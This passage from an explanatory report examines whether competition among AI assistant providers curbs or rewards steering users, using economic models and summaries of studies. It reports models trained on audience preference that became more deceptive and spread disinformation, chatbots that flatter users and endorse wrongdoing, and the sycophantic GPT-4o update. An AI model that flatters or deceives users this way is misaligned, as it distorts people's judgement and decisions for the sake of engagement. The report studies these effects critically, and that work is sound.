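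Querying also has a drawback if rivals have learned to influence their users. A rival's answers show what its model does, which may differ from what its users want. If the rival's model flatters people, a provider that copies its answers will learn to flatter them too. Taking the median guards against this only if most of the queried models don't flatter.

### What a divided population means for influence

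Real AI assistants seem to be partly specialised. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 users, mostly through online technology communities. People came to ChatGPT for its interface, Claude for the quality of its answers, Grok for its content policy, and DeepSeek through word of mouth. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by the model-access service OpenRouter and a venture capital firm, found that no single model dominated and that different models led in different kinds of task. Neither study shows that retraining caused these differences.

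Most people in the survey used more than one assistant, so the groups in Dean and colleagues' theory may correspond better to types of task than to types of person. Someone might use one assistant for programming and another for personal advice. Several providers would then influence that person, but perhaps only one on each subject.

All these theories assume that users' preferences are fixed, so any conclusion about influence on users is an inference. Specialisation probably means that a provider gets feedback only from people who already like its model. Suppose a new version of an assistant is pushier than the last. A fifth of its users dislike this and rate it 3 out of 5, while the rest rate it 4.25, for an average of 4. If those who dislike it switch to a rival, the average rises to 4.25. An A/B test that counts departures will detect this loss once, but these people will be missing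 from the next test and from the data used to train the next version.

Competition helps people who notice that an assistant is pushy and mind it, because they can escape the provider's influence by leaving. The people who remain either like the pushiness or haven't noticed it. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a model had to recognise the 2% of users who were susceptible to manipulation. If such users gathered at one provider, training there could reward manipulation even in a model that treated everyone the same.

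Specialisation also weakens the argument that two competing firms are enough to remove each other's power, because a rival whose model is fitted to other people is a worse alternative. In the better outcome of the three-group example, the models are at 0.5 and 3.5. The second provider could move its model anywhere between 0.5 and 6.5, perhaps to sell more, and the group at 3.5 would still do no better by leaving. In the worse outcome, the second provider's model is at 1.83, and it would lose the group at 1 as soon as the model went above 2. The division that serves users better therefore gives the second provider more room to steer them.

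Querying rivals could reduce that room. If the provider at 0.5 learned from its rival's answers and moved to 1.1, the best single model for everyone, it would become a better alternative for the group at 3.5. The rival could then move only between 1.1 and 5.9 without losing the group. But the average loss of the first provider's own users would rise from 0.25 to 0.61, so it might not want to move. A language model can give different people different answers, which should reduce this trade-off.

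If users adapt to their providers, as in the earlier engagement example, a poor division of the market can come to look like a good one. Suppose that, in the outcome with models at 0 and 1.83, the ideals of the groups at 1 and 3.5 move a tenth of the way towards their shared provider's model each round. The average of their ideals stays at 1.83, so retraining doesn't change the model, but their losses fall by 19% a round, and the total loss eventually goes from 0.83 to zero.

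If the same thing happened with a single provider, everyone would end up wanting a model at 1.1. With two providers, people would split into two camps, at 0 and 1.83 or at 0.5 and 3.5. Competition would preserve some variety in what people want, but the providers' starting models would determine which preferences survived.

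## The view that competition rewards flattery and persuasion

Competition protects users only if they choose the providers that serve them well. If they choose whichever assistant pleases or persuades them most, a provider that limits flattery and persuasion will lose users, and the data they would have produced, to one that doesn't. On this view, competition strengthens the pull toward influencing users.

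Collina and colleagues assume that users know how each model behaves and judge it by the results of its advice. In practice, people seldom find out how good the advice was. They know straight away whether a conversation was pleasant or convincing, so they may choose a model on that basis. Each provider then retrains on the users it has attracted, whose ratings favour pleasant or convincing conversations.

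### A gain from outdoing rivals

In the running example, each provider earns c for every unit of daily use, m, and its lean, δ, is how far its prediction exceeds m. A higher prediction means more reminders and suggestions. Suppose some users take the pushier assistant to be the more attentive one and move to it. A provider then gains an extra k for each unit by which its prediction exceeds r, the average of its rivals' predictions. Provider i now minimises

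½(xᵢ − m)² − cm − k(xᵢ − r).

Raising the prediction by a small amount s still costs (xᵢ − m)(1 − b)s in accuracy, but it now earns cbs + ks. The provider stops when the two are equal, which gives

δ = (cb + k)/(1 − b).

The table uses the earlier values of a = 1, c = 1 and a total influence B of 0.5, so with five providers, each has an influence b of 0.1.

| Market | k | Lean, δ | Each provider's prediction | Requests per day |
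|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | no rivals | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Five providers | 0 | 0.11 | 2.22 | 2.11 |
| Five providers | 0.4 | 0.56 | 3.11 | 2.56 |
| Five providers | 0.8 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Five providers | 1.2 | 1.44 | 4.89 | 3.44 |

Five competing providers lean less than a monopoly when k is below 0.8 and more when k is above 0.8. Adding more providers doesn't help much, because although it shrinks b and therefore the gain from steering, the lean approaches k instead of zero.

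In this contest, all the providers lean by the same amount, so xᵢ equals r and the extra gain is zero for everyone. Once k passes 0.8, the contest hurts the providers too. A cartel of the five would choose a lean of 1, so they would all earn more if they agreed to lean less, but any provider that leaned less on its own would lose users.

Under competition, myopic training removes only part of the problem. A provider that trains this way treats m as fixed, so raising its prediction by s lowers its payoff by (xᵢ − m)s and raises it by ks. The provider stops raising its prediction when the lean, δ, equals k. Myopic training therefore cuts the lean from 1 to zero for a monopoly, but only from 1 to 0.8 for five providers with k at 0.8, because the reward for outdoing rivals comes from users' present choices, not from later changes in their behaviour.

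The value of k could also be negative. If users dislike a pushy assistant, a provider gains by leaning less than its rivals, and at k = −0.1 none of the five providers leans at all. The argument therefore depends on how people respond to flattery and persuasion, and on how much of the reward comes from having rivals.

### Three simulated markets

In *Moloch's Bargain*, the best-known experiment on this question, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience in three markets. ("Moloch" is a nickname, from an essay by Scott Alexander, for competition that leaves everyone worse off.) The models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign speeches based on the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the source material.

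GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, each described in a short biography. The model being trained wrote two versions of each text, and the characters chose between them. In rejection fine-tuning, El and Zou trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In their second method, text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the characters thought of both versions. Afterwards, the trained model competed against the untrained one, and GPT-4o checked the texts for harmful content.

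El and Zou's headline figures are a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% increase in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The increases in sales and engagement are percentage points above the 50% of contests that a model would win against its equal. The two sales figures also come from different training runs, as the results for individual runs make clear:

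| Market, model and method | Contests won against the untrained model | Type of harm | Texts affected before training | Texts affected after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales, Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% |
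| Social media, Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Harm and success didn't always increase together. Llama's posts became more popular and contained less disinformation, while Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive without selling more. The test for disinformation was also narrow, covering only numbers that didn't appear in the source. In one example, an article reported that at least 78 people had died in a bombing, and the trained model's post put the toll at 80.

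El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist language in speeches and misrepresentation in sales pitches again rose on average for both models under both methods. Disinformation in speeches didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. So the kind of harm that training produces seems to depend on what the audience likes.

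Simulated characters may like different things from people, so El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on human participants. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the simulated result. This shows that the training made the pitches more appealing to people, but the test didn't measure whether people would keep buying after receiving a product that didn't match its description. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication. They add that AI assistants may do more of the shopping in future, in which case a simulated audience would closely resemble the real one.

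More important for this question, El and Zou didn't compare markets with and without rivals. Both versions of each text came from the same model, and the trained model competed against an opponent only when they tested it. A monopolist could have trained its model the same way. The experiment shows that training on what an audience prefers can make a model less honest, which is one step in the argument, but it doesn't measure how much competition adds to this effect.

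When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task, OpenAI's system refused the job as unsafe, but it allowed the same training for sales and social media.

### People's preference for models that agree with them

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied flattery with real people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than humans. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. When given statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act in 47% of cases.

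Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of the Reddit disputes and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

People who had talked to the agreeable chatbot about their own conflict felt 25% more in the right than those who had talked to the critical one, and were 10% less willing to make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

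Participants also preferred the replies that had this effect. They rated agreeable replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. The argument depends on this combination, in which the same trait changes what people believe and gives them a reason to come back. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't reduce its effect on their judgement.

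Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, but their evidence is indirect. Participants had one interaction and said they intended to return, which did not commit them to doing so. The study also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, only one that disapproved of what participants had done. Some of the gap may therefore reflect a dislike of criticism rather than a liking for flattery, and a provider could satisfy both groups of users with an assistant that neither flatters nor criticizes.

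### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025 shows how users' preferences can enter a product through training. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that memory of past conversations could sometimes worsen sycophancy.

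Besides paying compliments, the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's written guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, but none of its pre-release checks measured it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a rival, had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI later said that releasing the model despite some expert testers' doubts was "the wrong call".

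OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that the model was misbehaving, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also committed to blocking future releases over problems with a model's personality, even when the A/B results are good.

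Both sides of the debate can cite this episode. The flattering model won the A/B test, which fits the argument. But when OpenAI released it to everyone, the company's most vocal users complained immediately, and OpenAI withdrew it within days despite the test result. The reversal was only partial, because Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version was also too flattering, by chief executive Sam Altman's own account. OpenAI kept that version because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

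Later events give more evidence about the role of rivals. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose a friendlier personality.

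Pressure grew again that winter, when OpenAI declared a "code red". According to a newspaper report reproduced by Low (2025), training on user feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, but it had also raised the number of daily users by what one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump. Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects and could now benefit from the approach.

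These reports come closer than any experiment to showing that competition itself raises the reward for pleasing users. A company made its model less flattering, faced stronger rivals, and responded by trying to win back users who missed the warmth. But the reports describe what managers wanted, and warmth differs from sycophancy because a friendly model can still tell a user that a plan is bad.

### Whether a monopolist would flatter as much

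Even a monopolist has a reason to collect ratings, because thumbs-up data are cheap, and it would also learn to flatter if it trained on them. In the example, suppose ratings reward any provider by q for each unit it raises its prediction, whether or not it has competitors. A monopoly's lean is then (cB + q)/(1 − B), and each competing provider's lean is (cb + q + k)/(1 − b).

If q is 0.4, the monopoly leans by 1.8. Five providers lean by 0.56 if k is zero, and they lean more than the monopoly only if k exceeds 1.12. Ratings affect the monopoly more because its users follow its predictions more closely, so leaning reduces its accuracy less. A flattering assistant in a competitive market is therefore weak evidence against competition, because a monopolist might flatter the same users even more.

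A monopolist, however, can more easily ignore ratings. If it reduces flattery because it decides flattery is bad for people, it risks losing only the users who would rather use no assistant. A provider with close rivals also risks losing users to them. Competition may therefore do little to create the temptation to flatter but make it harder to resist. OpenAI's message to staff in October 2025 is consistent with this.

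To separate q from k, a researcher would need to compare the same training method with and without a rival. The researcher could let some simulated users leave for a competitor and keep the others with one provider. El and Zou's markets could be adapted for this by training each model against the other's latest output and training a control model on ratings alone.

### How much agreement users want

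If the argument is right, models should become more sycophantic over time as providers try to outdo one another. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, looked for this trend by sending the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and measuring how often each model's reply supported the direction in which the user was leaning. Newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

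They also found little demand for more flattery. In their main experiment, 1,510 people each made ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Before some decisions, participants talked to a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT, and before others, to the same chatbot with an added instruction to make them feel confident in their first inclination. Of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised, 62% supported what the participant already wanted to do. With the added instruction, 77% did.

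Participants found the more flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, though the difference was only marginally significant. Their answer about using it again had a small chance of determining which chatbot they would get later, so it was a better measure of demand than a stated intention.

The ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite inclinations closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, apparently because it told them things they hadn't considered. This was also unexpected, as 82% of the 249 researchers surveyed had predicted that it would push people further towards their first inclinations. With the more flattering chatbot, this convergence almost disappeared, so flattery harmed people's decisions mainly by cancelling out the benefit of the advice.

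Personal problems may be different. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, asked 500 people to describe a situation they wanted advice on and discuss it briefly with three unlabelled chatbots. One was sycophantic, one was neutral and one challenged what they said. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

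The three studies are compatible if people want a moderate amount of agreement. Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with disapproval. Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral chatbot used a second step to remove validating language from its replies. Conlon and Schwardmann started with a chatbot that already agreed with people much of the time, and found that people didn't want more agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level users like best.

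If so, k isn't a constant. Suppose k = 1 − 2δ, so that it falls from 1 when providers don't lean at all to zero at a lean of 0.5, and is negative beyond that. Five providers then settle at a lean of 0.38, which is more than the 0.11 they would choose if users didn't care, but far less than the monopoly's 1. Under these assumptions, competition moves providers towards the amount of flattery that users like, but not beyond it. That amount may not be good for users, as the experiments on personal conflicts show.

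### Whether the preference lasts

If people tired of flattery after a few conversations, providers would have little reason to supply it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) offers some support for this possibility. In the study, people used chatbots for a month, and some of the chatbots tried to build a relationship with them. In the first conversation, these were 11 percentage points more engaging than chatbots that avoided relationships. Their appeal then declined with use, and people preferred a moderate amount of relationship-building to a lot of it.

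Flattery kept its appeal better in a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. They assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Each chatbot user had 12 conversations about personal matters. People continued to find the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than the others and to feel better after talking to it. Chatbot users felt increasingly understood over the three weeks, and this feeling grew fastest with the sycophantic chatbot, even though it had no memory of earlier conversations.

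The trial also found that, by the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. They were less satisfied with their real social interactions than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. If people who have become used to easy understanding also expect it from other assistants, a candid provider will find them harder to please. In the example, if users have had enough flattery at a lean of 1 instead of 0.5, and k falls at the same rate as before, the five providers settle at a lean of 0.72 instead of 0.38.

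But Ibrahim and colleagues paid participants to complete the conversations, so they couldn't observe who would have returned unprompted. About 84% of those with a chatbot finished all 12 sessions, and the dropout rate didn't differ significantly between groups. The best evidence on return visits comes from OpenAI's A/B test, but the company has published no figures from it. No provider appears to have released data comparing long-term retention across models that differ in sycophancy.

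The retirement of GPT-4o in February 2026 is ambiguous evidence about how many users want a more flattering assistant. Attached users protested, but only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used the model every day, according to an OpenAI figure reported by Fortune (2026). This could mean that few people want such an assistant. It could also mean that most people use whatever model they are given, just as many Google users in an experiment kept using Bing after Allcott and colleagues made it their default.

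### Users who leave because of flattery

Some people stop confiding in an assistant when they think it is flattering them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who stopped conversing with ChatGPT and used it only for practical tasks. Many believed OpenAI had deliberately made it agreeable to keep them engaged. In Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment, 45.4% of participants preferred the neutral or the challenging chatbot, and those who chose the challenging one tended to say its advice was the most objective. A rival provider could try to win such users with a more candid assistant.

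If it succeeded, the flattering provider would keep only the users who like flattery and retrain on their ratings, as in the earlier example of the pushy assistant.

Users also have to be able to recognise a candid provider. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often described the sycophantic model as objective, fair or honest when it had only repeated their own view. Those who thought an adviser was objective were also more strongly affected when it agreed with them. People who want candour may therefore choose an assistant that flatters them and rate it as honest, and its provider will receive those ratings as feedback.

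## The view that a data advantage shields providers from competition

A provider with many users can learn from all of them. It may then serve each person better than a smaller rival could, even if the rival has a better training method or a more candid assistant. On this view, competition protects users less as one provider's data advantage grows, because users who leave would get worse service.

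*AI and the Economy* (2026) describes how such a lead can grow. More users produce more data, the data improve the product, and the better product attracts more users, until a few firms may hold most of the market. But AI also lowers some barriers to entry, since a small firm can rent a powerful model instead of building one. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models the feedback loop between users and data mathematically. It finds that several providers can share the market indefinitely if the loop is weaker than a certain threshold, but that one provider takes the whole market if the loop is stronger.

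### Service from one user's data or from everyone's

*Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) examines whether competition still makes providers serve people well in such a market. In the model, two providers each commit to a learning algorithm. Each user then picks a provider and stays with it, and each provider wants as many users as possible.

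The learning task is a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options of unknown value. Exploring, which means trying an unfamiliar option, may give a worse result now but provides information for later choices. R_A(n) is the total value that one user gets from algorithm A when n people use it. It usually rises with n because the provider learns from everyone's results.

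With only one user, two providers are enough to guarantee the best possible service, max R_A(1). If neither offered it, either could win the user by offering it, as in Bertrand's account of price competition.

An example shows what changes with more users. Suppose each user asks an assistant for help twice. A standard answer is worth 0.5. A new answer has a 0.4 probability of being worth 1 to every user and is otherwise worthless to all of them. One trial reveals whether it works. A provider with a single user should try the new answer first. The first request is then worth 0.4 on average. The second is worth 0.7 on average, because the provider repeats the new answer if it worked and returns to the standard one if it didn't. The total is 1.1, compared with 1 for giving the standard answer twice.

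A provider with ten users does best by giving each user the new answer first with a probability of about 28%, rather than experimenting on all of them. At least one user then almost certainly gets it, everyone benefits from the result, and the average value rises to 1.16.

Now suppose all ten people use provider 1, which has a mediocre algorithm that gives them each 1.12. Provider 2 has the best algorithm but no users. Anyone who moved there alone would get at most 1.1, because provider 2 would have only that person's data to learn from. Nobody moves, although each would get 1.16 if all ten moved together.

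The same reasoning works for any value between 1.1 and 1.16. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions on the algorithms, every level of quality from max R_A(1) to max R_A(N) can occur in equilibrium when N users choose between providers with separate data. Equilibrium quality can't fall below max R_A(1), the best a provider can achieve with one user's data, because a rival could offer better quality and win users one at a time.

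The worst of these outcomes can easily arise when one provider enters first. That provider starts with all the users, and a later entrant can attract them only by offering one person more than the first provider offers everyone. Any data the first provider collected before the rival arrived make this even harder.

It is unclear how much of this applies to AI assistants. In the model's equilibria, all users end up with the same provider whenever at least one of the algorithms improves with more users. Real users are spread over several assistants, so someone who leaves a large provider can usually switch to another that already has many users. In the example, if provider 2 already had five users, a newcomer could get up to 1.15 there, which is almost as good as the best service for ten. The general data that all AI companies train on should also narrow the gap, because user data improves an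 assistant less when it is already good.

People in the model also can't change providers after they have chosen. The researchers left that possibility open for markets with separate data.

### Why pooled data can discourage exploration

If separate data protect a poor provider, an obvious remedy is to make providers share what they learn. Then a provider could not make up for a bad algorithm by having more users. Policy reports have proposed shared access to data for this reason.

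But Jagadeesan and colleagues found that pooling brings a different problem, free-riding. Exploration disadvantages the user who receives the unfamiliar answer, while everyone benefits from the information. Each user would therefore prefer a provider that leaves the exploring to its rival.

In the example, suppose both providers see every result and give 28% of users the new answer first. A user who always got the standard answer first but still benefited from the other nine users' trials would receive 1.19 instead of 1.16. A provider that offered this would win users, so its rival must explore less too. Exploration falls until a user's own chance of discovering something just makes up for what the user gives up by trying the new answer first.

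| Situation | Chance that a given user gets the new answer first | Chance that anyone does | Value per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user | 100% | 100% | 1.10 |
| Ten users, best policy for the group | 28% | 96% | 1.16 |
| Ten users, competing providers with pooled data | 7% | 54% | 1.10 |

Ten people with pooled data end up no better off than one person alone. Each provider gives individual users exactly what suits them, given what the others are doing, so the group learns too little.

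The example is extreme. In one case that Jagadeesan and colleagues constructed, both providers use the same algorithm in only one equilibrium, and its quality lies strictly between the one-user and group optima. Pooling would then help users if the market had settled on a bad equilibrium, but harm them if it had settled on a good one.

Too much competition can discourage exploration even when firms don't share data. In *Competing Bandits* (2020), users arrive one at a time and choose between two firms, each of which learns only from the people who choose it. Under intense competition, both firms adopt a "greedy" algorithm that always gives the answer that looks best so far, and users do badly. Firms explore better if some users come to them regardless, either because people choose less carefully or because one firm started first. A head start can therefore make useful experiments possible,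 though it can also protect bad service. An earlier paper with the same main title, *Competing Bandits* (2017), describes an inverted U, with firms using the best algorithms at intermediate levels of competition.

A lead in data doesn't always grow, either. *Equilibrium Characterization for Data Acquisition Games* (Dong, Elzayn and colleagues, 2019) models two firms bidding for a new dataset that only one can have. In the simplest version of the model, a firm's market share equals its share of the data, so a firm with four times as much data as its rival has 80% of the market. Suppose the new dataset is as large as the rival's existing one, and both firms want it and have an even chance of getting it. The leader's share becomes 83% if it wins and 67% if it loses, which averages to 75%, down from 80%.

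Dong and colleagues found that the gap narrows on average in every equilibrium. Users would be better off, with fewer errors overall, if the leader got the data, because more of them use its product. However, firms in this model buy data, whereas AI providers collect feedback from their own users.

### When better data leave some users without a good option

Providers' data can affect users even when no provider has an advantage. In *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues (2023) gave every provider the same information and studied how improving it affects users. Each provider predicts a label for each user. Users choose a provider whose prediction is right for them, and pick at random if several are right or none is.

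In the main example, three providers serve users they can't tell apart. The correct label is 1 for 60% of users and 0 for the other 40%. If all three providers predicted 1, each would get a third of the market, but one that switched to 0 would get 40%. In equilibrium, two providers therefore predict 1 and get 30% each, while the third predicts 0 and gets 40%. Every user can find a correct prediction, so users' average loss is zero, although any single model would be wrong for at least 40% of users.

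With better data, the providers can now distinguish two equal groups of users. The label is 1 for 40% of the first group and 80% of the second. The best single model would predict 0 for the first group and 1 for the second, which lowers its error from 0.4 to 0.3. In the first group, the three providers again offer both answers. In the second group, a provider that predicted 0 would win only 20% of users, less than the third it gets by agreeing with the others. All three therefore predict 1, and 20% of the group has no correct prediction to choose. Users' average loss across both groups rises from zero to 0.1, even though the best single model has become more accurate.

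With m equal providers and two possible answers, somebody offers the less common answer if its share of a group is above 1/m, and nobody does if it is below. The effect of better data therefore depends on the number of providers:

| Providers | Users' loss with poor data | Users' loss with better data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |

Even with better data, users are better off with three providers than with one, and six would restore a perfect choice. The example shows that more accurate models do not always help users, but it is not a reason to prefer a monopoly.

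The researchers found similar reversals with real images, using simulated providers that trained simple classifiers on features from several existing neural networks. With three or four providers, users did better with features from ResNet50 than with those from AlexNet, an older network. With five or eight, users did better with AlexNet's features, even though a single provider would have made more errors with them than with ResNet50's.

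A provider may also have an advantage in reputation. Suppose 80% of users pick the better-known of two providers when both give the same answer. If 40% of users need the less common answer, the smaller provider gets only 20% of the market by copying its rival and 40% by offering that answer. But the larger provider can then raise its share from 60% to 80% by copying the smaller one, which does better by switching again. The only equilibrium therefore has both choosing at random. Jagadeesan and colleagues' formula gives an average loss of 0.22, compared with 0.4 for two providers with equal reputations. In this case, a dominant brand helps users who need the less common answer, because its smaller rival gains little by imitating it.

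### When providers offer the same thing

*A Market for Accuracy* (Einav and Rosenfeld, 2025) studies the case where users with no good option can leave the market instead of picking a provider at random. Providers then have more reason to offer something different, because it can bring in people whom no provider was serving.

In the analysis, whether two firms choosing between two models pick different ones depends on how many users each model serves correctly when the other fails. The firms choose different models unless one of these numbers is more than twice the other. In both examples below, model 1 is right for 80% of users and model 2 for 70%.

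| Only model 1 right | Only model 2 right | Both right | Firms' choice | Users served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15% | 55% | One model each | 95% |
| 15% | 5% | 65% | Both use model 1 | 80% |

In the second case, a firm that used model 2 would get 37.5% of users (half of those for whom both models are right, plus the 5% for whom only model 2 is right). It gets 40% if it uses model 1, as its rival does, so it chooses model 1 and leaves that 5% unserved.

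Einav and Rosenfeld also proved that, in equilibrium, neither of two firms can have more than two thirds of the users they serve between them, whereas in the market with separate data one provider can have everyone. Their result assumes that both firms train on the same data and can choose from the same models. They warn that when firms' data differ, a stable outcome may not exist, or firms may not reach it.

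In the experiments on criminal records, firms competed to predict whether people would be arrested again. With two firms, 85% of people could find a correct prediction. This share rose to 95% with three firms and 100% with five, so adding more firms could not raise it further. In a test with two firms, richer data again lowered the share, from 100% when the firms used only two features of each person to 84% when they used all the available features.

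Moving first sometimes gave a firm an advantage that did not come from data. In one market with three firms, the first to adapt its model won 36% of users, and the other two shared the rest. The first firm's model was right for less than half of the population, but it had specialised in people whom the others served badly.

Many companies rent models from developers instead of training their own. In *Market Games for Generative Models*, Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026) analyse platforms that all choose from the same pool of models. Users go to the platform that serves them best, and a platform's payoff is its number of users multiplied by the quality they receive. The researchers' examples have two platforms and two equally large groups of users, A and B:

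| Available models, with quality for A and B | Platforms' choice | Average quality for users |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (0.90, 0.35) and model 2 (0.85, 0.80) | One model each | 0.85 |
| Model 1 (0.60, 0.65) and model 2 (0.70, 0.95) | Both use model 2 | 0.825 |
| The models in the first row and model 3 (0.91, 0.77) | Both use model 3 | 0.84 |

Each model's average quality is the same in the first row as in the second. But model 1 is the best choice for group A in the first row, so one platform adopts it. No platform adopts it in the second row because it is worse for both groups.

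The last row shows how a new model can make users worse off. Model 3 is the best of the three on average. A platform that stayed with model 2 would win only group B, for a payoff of 0.40, but each platform gets 0.42 if both use model 3. Both therefore switch to model 3, which raises quality by 0.01 for group A and lowers it by 0.03 for group B.

Sometimes the platforms never settle on which models to use. Wei and colleagues give an example with three models that work like rock, paper and scissors. Each model attracts two of three user groups against one of the other models, but only one group against the other. The losing platform always does better by switching to the third model, which makes its rival the loser.

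In tests with image generators, additional platforms improved the quality available to users, though never to the highest level possible. Additional models increased variety only if they served different people from the existing ones. When a new model was a strong substitute for the leader, platforms converged on it. (Several platforms that rent one model will also share its flaws.)

### How much steering a data advantage could protect

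None of these studies includes steering, so their implications for influence on users are inferred. With separate data, a large provider can keep its users while offering them less than it could, and it can use the difference to steer them. In the example with ten users, the provider could offer each person 1.16 but needs to offer only 1.10. It could add reminders or promotions that reduce what each user gets by up to 0.06, and no user would gain by leaving on their own. Jagadeesan and colleagues similarly suggest that advertising revenue could push a market towards the lower end of the range.

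The difference plays the same role as the surplus in Hardt and colleagues' bound on performative power, because a data advantage makes the user's best alternative worse. But the provider needs this protection only when users notice and dislike its influence, so a data advantage should protect a pushy assistant more than a flattering one that people enjoy.

More users also make it easier to find out which kinds of steering work. The random error in an A/B test shrinks with the square root of the number of people in it, so a provider with 100 times as many test users can detect effects a tenth as large. If a slightly pushier model brings people back more often, a large provider could measure that effect and select for it, even if a small provider might never notice it.

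The same protection could also make restraint easier. A provider with a comfortable lead can release a less flattering assistant, lose some goodwill at first, and keep most of its users while it learns whether they benefit. As in *Competing Bandits*, a provider that must win every user immediately has less freedom to experiment. Theories of data advantage therefore explain why a provider could steer its users without losing many of them, but whether it would depends on how it makes money and what its managers want.

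Pooling data would reduce a large provider's lead, but it could also spread that provider's influence. If one assistant has led its users to expect constant agreement, ratings that reflect this expectation will go into the shared data, and every other provider will train on them.

The prediction example suggests how candid assistants could disappear even without a data advantage. Label 1 can stand for users who want agreeable replies and label 0 for those who want candid ones. When three providers can't tell these users apart, one offers candour to win the 40% who want it. With better data, the providers can identify a group in which only 20% want candour, and none offers it to that group. A provider could avoid this by letting users choose the style of reply, though the model doesn't include that option.

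Users' preferences are also fixed in these models. Einav and Rosenfeld note that competition in their model changes which users are worth pursuing but has no real effect on the users themselves. If providers could change preferences, even small changes might matter a lot. Suppose 40% of a group want candid replies and one of three providers serves them. If the other two influenced users enough to reduce that share to 30%, the candid provider would gain users by copying its rivals, since an equal split would give it a third of the group. The 30% who still wanted candid replies would then have no candid assistant, and providers would no longer get feedback from people using one.

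## Whether users can leave: switching, lock-in and memory

Most arguments about competition assume that users can switch providers easily. If they can, a provider that steers people in ways they dislike will lose them to a rival, but so will a candid provider whose users would rather be flattered. When switching is hard, neither provider risks losing many users, and each has nearly a monopoly over those it already has.

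Economists call whatever makes leaving costly a switching cost. For an AI assistant, this includes the effort of setting up a new one and the loss of everything the old one remembered. Suppose two assistants would each be worth 10 to a user over the next year, and moving from one to the other would cost the equivalent of 2. The user's present provider can make its service worse by up to 2, perhaps by adding promotions, and the user still gains nothing by going. In Hardt and colleagues' bound on performative power, P ≤ 2LΔγ, a switching cost of s simply adds s to the surplus Δγ. (Narang and colleagues' loyalty parameter τ treats the cost as unlimited for some choices and zero for the rest.)

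### A bargain first, a worse deal later

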